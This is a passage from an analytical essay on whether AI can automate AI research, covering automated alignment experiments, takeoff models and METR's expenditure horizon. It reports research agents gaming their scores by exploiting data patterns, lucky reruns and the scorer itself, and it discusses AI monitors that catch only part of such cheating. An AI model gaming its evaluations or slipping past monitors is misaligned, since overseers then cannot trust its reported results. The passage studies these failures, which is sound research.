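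Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The score improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. This was not the best method (it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting), and they suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew. So the result doesn't show that the agents' discoveries are useless at scale, though it is the only test on a commercial model.

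The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, while others benefited from repeated lucky runs or used the scoring system to learn the answers. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. The tricks were so bad on the mathematics and code datasets that the team used those datasets only to check methods found elsewhere. Testing on data from a different source did not always expose the tricks, because the accidental patterns sometimes appeared there too.

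Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research moves from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can do better on without gaming them. They also conclude that AI may need less research taste than people assume, because it can also find good ideas by making many varied attempts and scoring them reliably. This second conclusion depends on attempts being quick. Each training run in this experiment took less than two hours, but a company cannot try hundreds of directions and keep the best if each one takes months to judge.

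A general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would offer a separate way to automate hard-to-check work. People could give AI imperfect feedback on the work, and the AI would learn to do better than the feedback. The experiment found methods only for cases where hidden answers existed, so using them on truly hard-to-check work means trusting that they still succeed when nobody can look up the answers.

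### A broader test with several scores

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a more practical job in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, invented facts and telling users what they want to hear.

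Chen and colleagues made the score harder to game. For each failure, agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and the score was zero if any one of them did not improve. A method also failed if it damaged the model's general abilities. On a further benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped with almost every failure in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised just one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

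Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best AI method beat the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human ideas closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

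Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents assigned different directions did better than agents given none. Chen and colleagues' agents all began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough to work with. Neither group of agents needed people to supply detailed methods. People contributed mainly by choosing the failures and building or selecting the benchmarks.

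In a part of the study that comes close to the loop in the feedback argument, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general.

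The two experiments suggest that good scores make results more likely to hold up outside the test setting. But Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to work with when a failure is new and has no benchmark. Progress is also slower when a failure shows up only during days of independent work, because each attempt then takes days instead of half an hour.

### When the score parts from the goal

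Every route except pure carry-over relies on a stand-in for what people want, whether a rubric, a test or a record of past choices. A stand-in can work well until a capable system optimises for it. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an automated research system a $50 budget to build a fast data store. The store was fast but sometimes lost users' changes, because the instructions were ambiguous about what counted as consistent. Another of the system's programs performed very well but had an error that only manual inspection revealed.

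Zheng and colleagues propose writing requirements in a formal language and accepting a program only with a machine-checked proof that it meets them. They doubt that stronger models alone would solve the problem, since those models could also exploit subtler gaps. Proofs suit databases, where a few standard operations cover most of what users need. Proofs can't help with a research question until somebody has defined mathematically what would make the question good.

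Another remedy is to have AI watch for gaming. Chen and colleagues used Claude to review all 1,601 of their agents' attempts. Claude caught cheating in 2.4% of them, though it may have missed some. None of the methods the researchers reported had involved cheating.

Li and colleagues tested how well such monitoring works. They collected 169 records of research agents gaming a score, most of them made by inserting violations into honest records, and asked eight models to find the offending steps. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a violation. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of the violations on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged were violations. A monitor this good would catch many cases, but training might still reward the ones it missed and so make them more common.

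### Results that are unsafe to test

A goal that can be measured directly may still be too dangerous to measure that way. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it in a dish avoids that risk, but the result may not apply to people.

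Research that makes AI more capable mostly avoids this problem. Nobody can score a research idea immediately, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results. An AI company can therefore use those results to train or select for research judgment, although the feedback would be slow and sparse. This is a serious reply to the selection argument, because the choice of research direction is hard to check mainly in the short run.

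Alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error for the systems that matter most. A company cannot deploy a dangerous superintelligence to see whether its safety methods failed and then correct them. It has to interpret indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

Bowkis and colleagues build a broader argument on this. Suppose a company uses AI agents to do alignment research, and then uses the results to estimate whether the next, more capable generation is safe. They argue that this can go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone:

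1. The estimate depends on judgments that people make unreliably, such as how much an experiment on a weak model says about a strong one.
2. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those that they don't.
3. Agents with the same training tend to make the same errors, so a large number of studies may provide much less evidence than it seems.
4. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Here, the result that exposes one may be a catastrophe.

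The third step can matter a lot. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies and find problems with both. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and trust the skill to carry over, but nobody can confirm that it did. The other is scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, for instance by splitting one hard judgment into easier ones. But some of the parts will still need judgment, and existing methods offer no way to combine them when their errors are related.

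Joe Carlsmith gave the best reply a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he argued that automated research can improve the evaluation methods themselves. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, how training generalises and how to detect deception. Many of these experiments have clear scores, even though the final safety judgment does not. For example, researchers can test whether an oversight method helps non-experts judge work that experts have already assessed. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend such tests.

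In an early example of what Carlsmith describes, the agents in Wen and colleagues' study improved a supervision method by working on cases with hidden answers. Automating checkable research would therefore plausibly help with the rest. But an oversight method that works wherever experts know the answer might still fail where nobody does, and the reply gives no way to find out in advance.

People could also respond to unreliable AI research by trusting it less. If a company gives a thousand AI-written studies the same weight as ten careful human ones, it is less likely to become overconfident, but it loses most of the speedup expected from automation. Better checking would then help it more than additional research output.

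## How the difficulty of the remaining tasks decides between acceleration and stall

The same feedback can lead to a steady acceleration or to a stall that lasts for years, depending on how much progress it takes to automate the remaining tasks. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Ten tasks in a row

Suppose AI research consists of ten tasks that each fill a tenth of researchers' time. AI learns to do them one after another, and once it can do a task, the task takes no time at all. By Amdahl's law, when AI has taken over k tasks:

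research speed = 10/(10 − k)

If automating each of the ten tasks requires as much further progress as researchers make in a year without AI, the first takes a full year. Research then runs at 10/9 of its original speed, so the second takes 0.9 years, the third 0.8, and so on down to 0.1 for the last. All ten take 5.5 years instead of 10.

Now suppose that the sixth task needs ten normal years, perhaps because nobody knows how to score it. AI takes over the first five tasks in 4 years, as before. It then takes over nothing new for 5 years, even though research runs at double speed throughout. The last four tasks take 1 more year. The total is 10 years, compared with 19 without AI.

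Both arguments hold in this case. Feedback saved nine years, and the first four years gave no warning of the stall. The table adds two more cases, with all times in calendar years:

| Progress that the tasks need | First five | Sixth | Last four | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal year each | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Ten for the sixth, one for the others | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten for the last, one for the others | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
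| One for each of the first five, 2.8 for each of the rest | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.2 |

The hard task takes only one year if it comes last, because research is by then running at ten times its normal speed. Spreading the difficulty across several tasks also avoids a long wait. The last row has the same 19 normal years of work as the second, but no wait is longer than 1.4 years.

A task takes longer to automate than the previous one only if difficulty has risen by a larger factor than research speed. When AI automates the fifth task, research speed rises from 1.67 to 2, so the sixth takes longer than the fifth only if it is more than 1.2 times as hard. Automating the ninth doubles the speed, so the tenth could be twice as hard as the ninth without taking longer. If difficulty rose just enough to cancel every speed-up, the last task would be ten times as hard as the first, and AI would automate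 exactly one task a year. Automation can therefore stay steady while difficulty rises gradually, and it stalls only if difficulty jumps suddenly.

The model leaves out the gradual automation of real tasks, but this makes little difference. If partial progress on the hard sixth task saved time in proportion, the stall would last 4.5 years instead of 5. It also leaves out chip shortages, which would matter more near the end, when the formula allows enormous speeds. If a shortage capped research at three times the normal speed, automating ten equal tasks would take 5.9 years. Finally, the model fixes the mix and order of tasks, and it sets each task's difficulty in advance, so researchers never discover a shortcut.

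The most important simplification is that faster research helps equally with every remaining task, which the selection side denies. If automated coding speeds up work on models that code better but not work on research judgment, the sixth task takes the full ten years to automate and all ten tasks take 15. Any of the routes to hard-to-check work described earlier, such as training on rubrics, would instead reduce the ten years of normal-speed research needed.

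### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the study of feedback between sectors, asked a similar question about the whole economy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to readily doing 100%. He measured the distance between these two points in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The time is roughly this distance divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

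His best guess is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible, because the evidence is weak and points in different directions:

| Evidence | Implied gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might be enough | about 100,000 times |
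| Animals and people with larger brains are more capable | about 100 times |
| Companies must reorganise work to use AI for part of a job, so AI may be nearly able to do whole jobs before it is worth using for a fifth of the work | smaller |
| The last tasks may require training on examples that each take a month of thought instead of a few seconds | over 100,000 times |

The last row is closest to the selection argument. If AI can learn to choose research directions only from attempts that take months, each lesson requires far more compute than a lesson in coding.

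In his simplest calculation, companies cross the first factor of ten quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Each further factor of ten takes about 2.5 years. Without any help from AI, a gap of 100 therefore takes 2.5 years to cross, a gap of 10,000 takes roughly 8, and a gap of 100 million takes 17.5. The range of plausible gaps alone changes the estimated time by a factor of seven.

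In Davidson's more detailed simulation, extra bottlenecks lengthened the crossing to about 12 years, but AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortened it to about 5, making it roughly 2.5 times as fast. The speedup is similar in the ten-task model. When the tasks are equally hard, going from two automated tasks to ten takes 8 years at the normal pace and 3.6 years with feedback, which is 2.2 times as fast.

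When he varied the assumptions across many simulations, the median was about 3 years for the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. For the research tasks, a tenth of simulations came in below 1.6 years and a tenth above 14.6. His simulation lets tasks substitute for one another more than Amdahl's law does. His best guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. At that value, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, depending on how many AI systems do the automated half.

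The framework can represent almost any difficulty as a larger gap, but it puts every task on one scale, where AI can do any task with enough effective compute. Davidson assumes that no new paradigm is necessary, and he lists the model's omission of data and training environments as a limitation. Someone who thinks research judgment lacks a usable training signal would object that no amount of effective compute may be enough to automate it, and a larger gap doesn't capture that objection.

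### Growth spurts

A stall can also come from the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two components, only one of which AI helps to improve. Reinforcement learning, for example, uses compute both for practice attempts and for adjusting the model's weights. If the compute costs of two necessary processes like these add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each one as follows:

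1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each term on the right is the compute that one process uses. When A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, the system uses two units of compute. If AI improves the second process tenfold, the system uses 1.1 units, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.82. A hundredfold improvement raises it by a factor of 1.98. The first process still uses one unit however much the second improves, so overall efficiency can at most double.

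The limit begins to weaken the feedback loop long before efficiency reaches it. Let s be the share of compute that the improvable process uses. A 1% gain in that process raises overall efficiency by s%, and s shrinks as the process gets cheaper. With φ, a and b as in the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, overall progress speeds up only if:

φ + a·b·s − (1 − s) > 1

Suppose φ is 0.5 and a·b is 0.9. If AI could improve the whole system, s would be 1 and the left side would be 1.4, above the threshold of 1. If the improvable process starts with 90% of the compute, the left side is 1.21, so progress still speeds up at first. But the left side drops below 1 once that share has fallen to about 79%. By then overall efficiency has only about doubled, and the rest of the possible tenfold gain comes at a slowing pace.

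Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They describe a second cause, a low limit on one kind of improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, whereas researchers have improved some other algorithms by several orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test.

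Cunningham and colleagues hold the other component fixed to isolate what AI contributes, but researchers can keep improving it, and people whom AI frees from work on the second component can join them. If the staff had been evenly divided, twice as many people would now work on the bottleneck. This resembles the stall in the ten-task model, when no further tasks are automated but research on the obstacle continues at double speed.

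An ongoing growth spurt is hard to tell from the start of a longer acceleration. The roughly doubled pace of progress at Anthropic could be either. Figures for each part of the training process would help to distinguish them, because in a spurt most of the gains would come from a few parts whose share of total compute was shrinking.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues' other model distinguishes narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop runs only through narrow capability. AI's ability to improve itself could therefore grow faster and faster while its usefulness for other work grew at an ordinary pace.

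Broad capability also accelerates only if the effect of better algorithms on it doesn't weaken too quickly. Suppose the loop through narrow capability has a total elasticity of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but the effect of efficiency on broad capability weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so broad capability grows more and more slowly even though algorithmic efficiency accelerates. If the effect weakened by only 0.1%, the total would be 1.1 and both would accelerate.

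Cunningham and colleagues say the division is a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it to cover easily checked work in general, including much of mathematics and coding. They also think narrow progress could lead to broader progress. An AI that optimises benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could quickly make AI better at work that provides little feedback.

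The model assumes that narrow capability is enough to keep improving algorithms, but the selection side disputes this for AI research. If further improvements depend on judging which unproven idea deserves a year of work, an AI that lacks that judgment cannot sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that narrow skills might produce only narrow improvements in algorithms, leaving the major breakthroughs to people. They have not yet combined their two models to work out what would follow.

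A gap between narrow and broad skills may also reflect what companies choose to work on. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research first, because gains there speed up everything that follows. On this view, other work gets less attention until the returns to accelerating research diminish. Teachers and novelists would see little automation until then, and a lot of it soon after, as companies turned to their work with much better tools.

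The same reasoning makes a sudden jump within AI research less likely, because companies are already looking for every easy gain. It also weakens the case for feedback, because if companies have tried hard to automate research judgment and AI is still worse at it than at coding, lack of effort is not a good explanation for the gap.

### Apples within reach

In the ten-task model, each automated task permanently speeds up research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe agents that make discoveries of their own without having this effect. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can eventually pick any apple, while a robot picks low apples cheaply and cannot reach the high ones. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then:

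share left = λ·e^(−h − r) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h)

Here h is spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and r is the same product for the robot. The first term represents the low apples, which both can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick.

For example, suppose half the apples are low, people would pick half of all the apples for $100,000, and the robot finds low apples ten times as fast for the same money:

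| Spending | Picked by people alone | Picked by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $32,000 | 20% | 44% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $200,000 | 75% | 50% |

The robot is far ahead of people at first but then makes almost no progress. One robot with a budget of $100,000 is worth as much as people with the same budget, but two robots are not worth twice as much, because they pick the same apples. The company should run the robot until it has spent about $32,000 and then go back to people, because at that point another dollar buys as much progress from people as from the robot. Getting that far with people would have cost about $85,000, so the robot saves about $53,000.

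From then on, people halve the number of remaining apples with every $100,000 they spend, the same pace as without the robot. The robot makes progress jump ahead once, and each new generation of robots with a longer reach would bring another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release models often, agents also help people with their own work, and human discoveries open up new opportunities for agents.

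In several cases, AI agents have found improvements that were relatively easy to make. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days with the code that trains a small model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept roughly 20, which cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but they were mostly adjustments to settings.

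In NanoGPT, the competition to train a small model quickly, one human entry cut training time by 21% with Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model's weights. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Of two entries from AI systems, one saved about 1.2% by replacing slow code with a faster library call, and the other saved about 0.9% by combining two operations on the chip.

Acceleration becomes possible in the second version of the model, where every improvement the agents find goes into the next generation of AI and extends its reach. Suppose an extra centimetre of reach gives the robot access to enough new apples to add another 0.8 centimetres in the next generation. The following generations add 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and the total gain levels off at 5 centimetres, including the first. If each centimetre adds 1.2 instead, every gain is larger than the last.

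Formally, Cunningham and Shetty find that progress sustains itself without people if:

f(λ)·β > 1

In this condition, f(λ) is the density of apples at the height agents have reached, and β is how much reach each apple adds. The density can change with height, so progress can speed up where apples are dense and stop where they are sparse. A sparse stretch plays the same role as the hard sixth task, and agents can cross it only if people pick enough of the apples above it to extend the next generation's reach. Cunningham and Shetty don't know how the density changes with height, and they present the self-improving version only as a proof of concept.

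Even AI's current reach is uncertain. They estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work on well-optimised algorithms, and in another, about a month.

### Measuring the reach in dollars

The robot and the people pick the same number of apples at a budget of $100,000, and this budget can serve as a measure of the robot's ability. METR (2026) calls it the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent does better below that budget, and people do better above it.

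METR estimated the horizon of several models on NanoGPT. The human cost given earlier, about $2,500 for each 1% reduction in training time, comes from interviews with two prolific contributors, whose answers imply about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR then started six long agent runs from a March 2026 record that trained the NanoGPT model in about 86 seconds. Each agent had continuous access to four powerful computers for its experiments.

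The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from lucky runs and disappeared when METR tested the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At the human rate, $3,000 buys about 20 hours of work, which reduces training time by about 1.2%.

These amounts are small compared with the total human effort on the competition, which was worth about $250,000 according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR concludes that agents working alone have not dramatically affected progress on NanoGPT.

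METR expects a better setup to make the agents cheaper, since experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but doubts that it would let them find larger improvements. The estimate of human cost is also rough, and an error in it would change every horizon, though probably not the order of the models.

Other biases could make the agents look better or worse than they are. A company may have trained its model on NanoGPT, which would make it do better here than on new problems. Other AI systems had contributed to the competition before METR's starting point, so some of the easier improvements had already been made. METR did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most AI-assisted research happens. The Decoder points out that the test also leaves out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

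NanoGPT is close to an ideal task for AI according to the selection argument, because success is measured by a single number, a training run takes less than two minutes, and an agent can make as many attempts as its budget allows. The agents still ran out of ideas after spending a few thousand dollars, so a clear score doesn't guarantee continued progress. Part of the remaining difficulty may be finding deep ideas rather than checking them, which better ways of scoring research would not solve by themselves.

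The expenditure horizon could also show when the obstacle has gone, because it exists only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If agents kept finding improvements as cheaply as people at every budget, the two curves would no longer cross and there would be no horizon. METR says this would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions if it happened across all of the research behind leading models.

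### What forecasters assume about the gap

Any forecast of when AI will automate research includes a guess about the remaining tasks, even if unstated. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

The ten-task model illustrates what this requires. Suppose AI had taken over five of the ten tasks by the time of the forecast, so that research ran at double speed. AI would then have to take over the other five in about 2 years and 8 months. If they were equally hard, each could need at most about 1.8 years of progress at the normal pace, or almost nine years in total. If the last four needed only one such year each, the next task could need at most about 3.3. A single task as hard as the sixth in the earlier example would delay the date by more than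 three years.

Clark expects AI to keep getting better at engineering, but thinks there is little evidence so far that it can produce the rare insights that change a field's direction. His forecast can still be right if known methods are enough for an AI to build its successor, but that AI might still depend on people for the ideas that make later generations much better.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explicitly includes judgment in its model. Cunningham and Shetty note that the December 2025 version represents the research taste of both people and AI. But it still describes the state of progress with one number, software efficiency. They doubt that such a model can reproduce the jumps in the apple-picking model, because two equally efficient algorithms can have very different numbers of easy improvements left.

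In a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025, other forecasters made predictions about speed instead of ability. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Cunningham and colleagues count this survey and Clark's forecast as evidence for acceleration.

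The survey's low probabilities imply less scepticism about automation than they seem to, because tripling the growth rate of effective compute is harder than tripling the speed of research. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, algorithmic progress would have to become about 5.7 times as fast to triple the combined growth rate while training compute kept growing as before. In the ten-task model, reaching that speed requires automating nine tasks. Someone could therefore expect AI to take over most research tasks by 2029 and still give a low probability to the event in the survey.

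The survey is also more than a year old, so its respondents had not seen the coding gains of late 2025 and 2026 and might answer differently now. Clark's forecast is limited as evidence too, because he works at a company that is trying to bring the event about and sees data that outsiders cannot check.

Arvind Narayanan doubts that any single event will settle the question. In a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that if a company announced an AI that built its own successor, it could mean very different things. The AI might have automatically tried thousands of small changes and kept those that worked, which he regards as a glorified version of existing search software. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI.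 He expects AI to improve in speed and efficiency first, because those are easy to verify, and he calls creativity the clearest example of something that is hard to verify.

He also separates self-improvement from its supposed consequences. An AI that improves itself won't necessarily think like a person, be able to do most valuable work or become superintelligent. Some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it.

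Narayanan's main example of work that remains after its central task is automated is software engineering. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish their work 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the job is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks both may be growing as code gets cheaper to produce. In the ten-task model, this would mean new tasks join the end of the list while AI automates the ones already on it.

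His case is strongest for the economy, where many separate obstacles can keep a better model from having an effect. AI research has fewer obstacles, and the claim that no laboratory milestone is decisive depends on how the difficulty is distributed. No single advance changes much if the difficulty is spread over many tasks, as in the last row of the ten-task table. But if most of it is in one task, the advance that solves that task matters far more than any before it. In the example with the hard sixth task, AI takes over no tasks for five years, then takes over all the remaining ones within a year.
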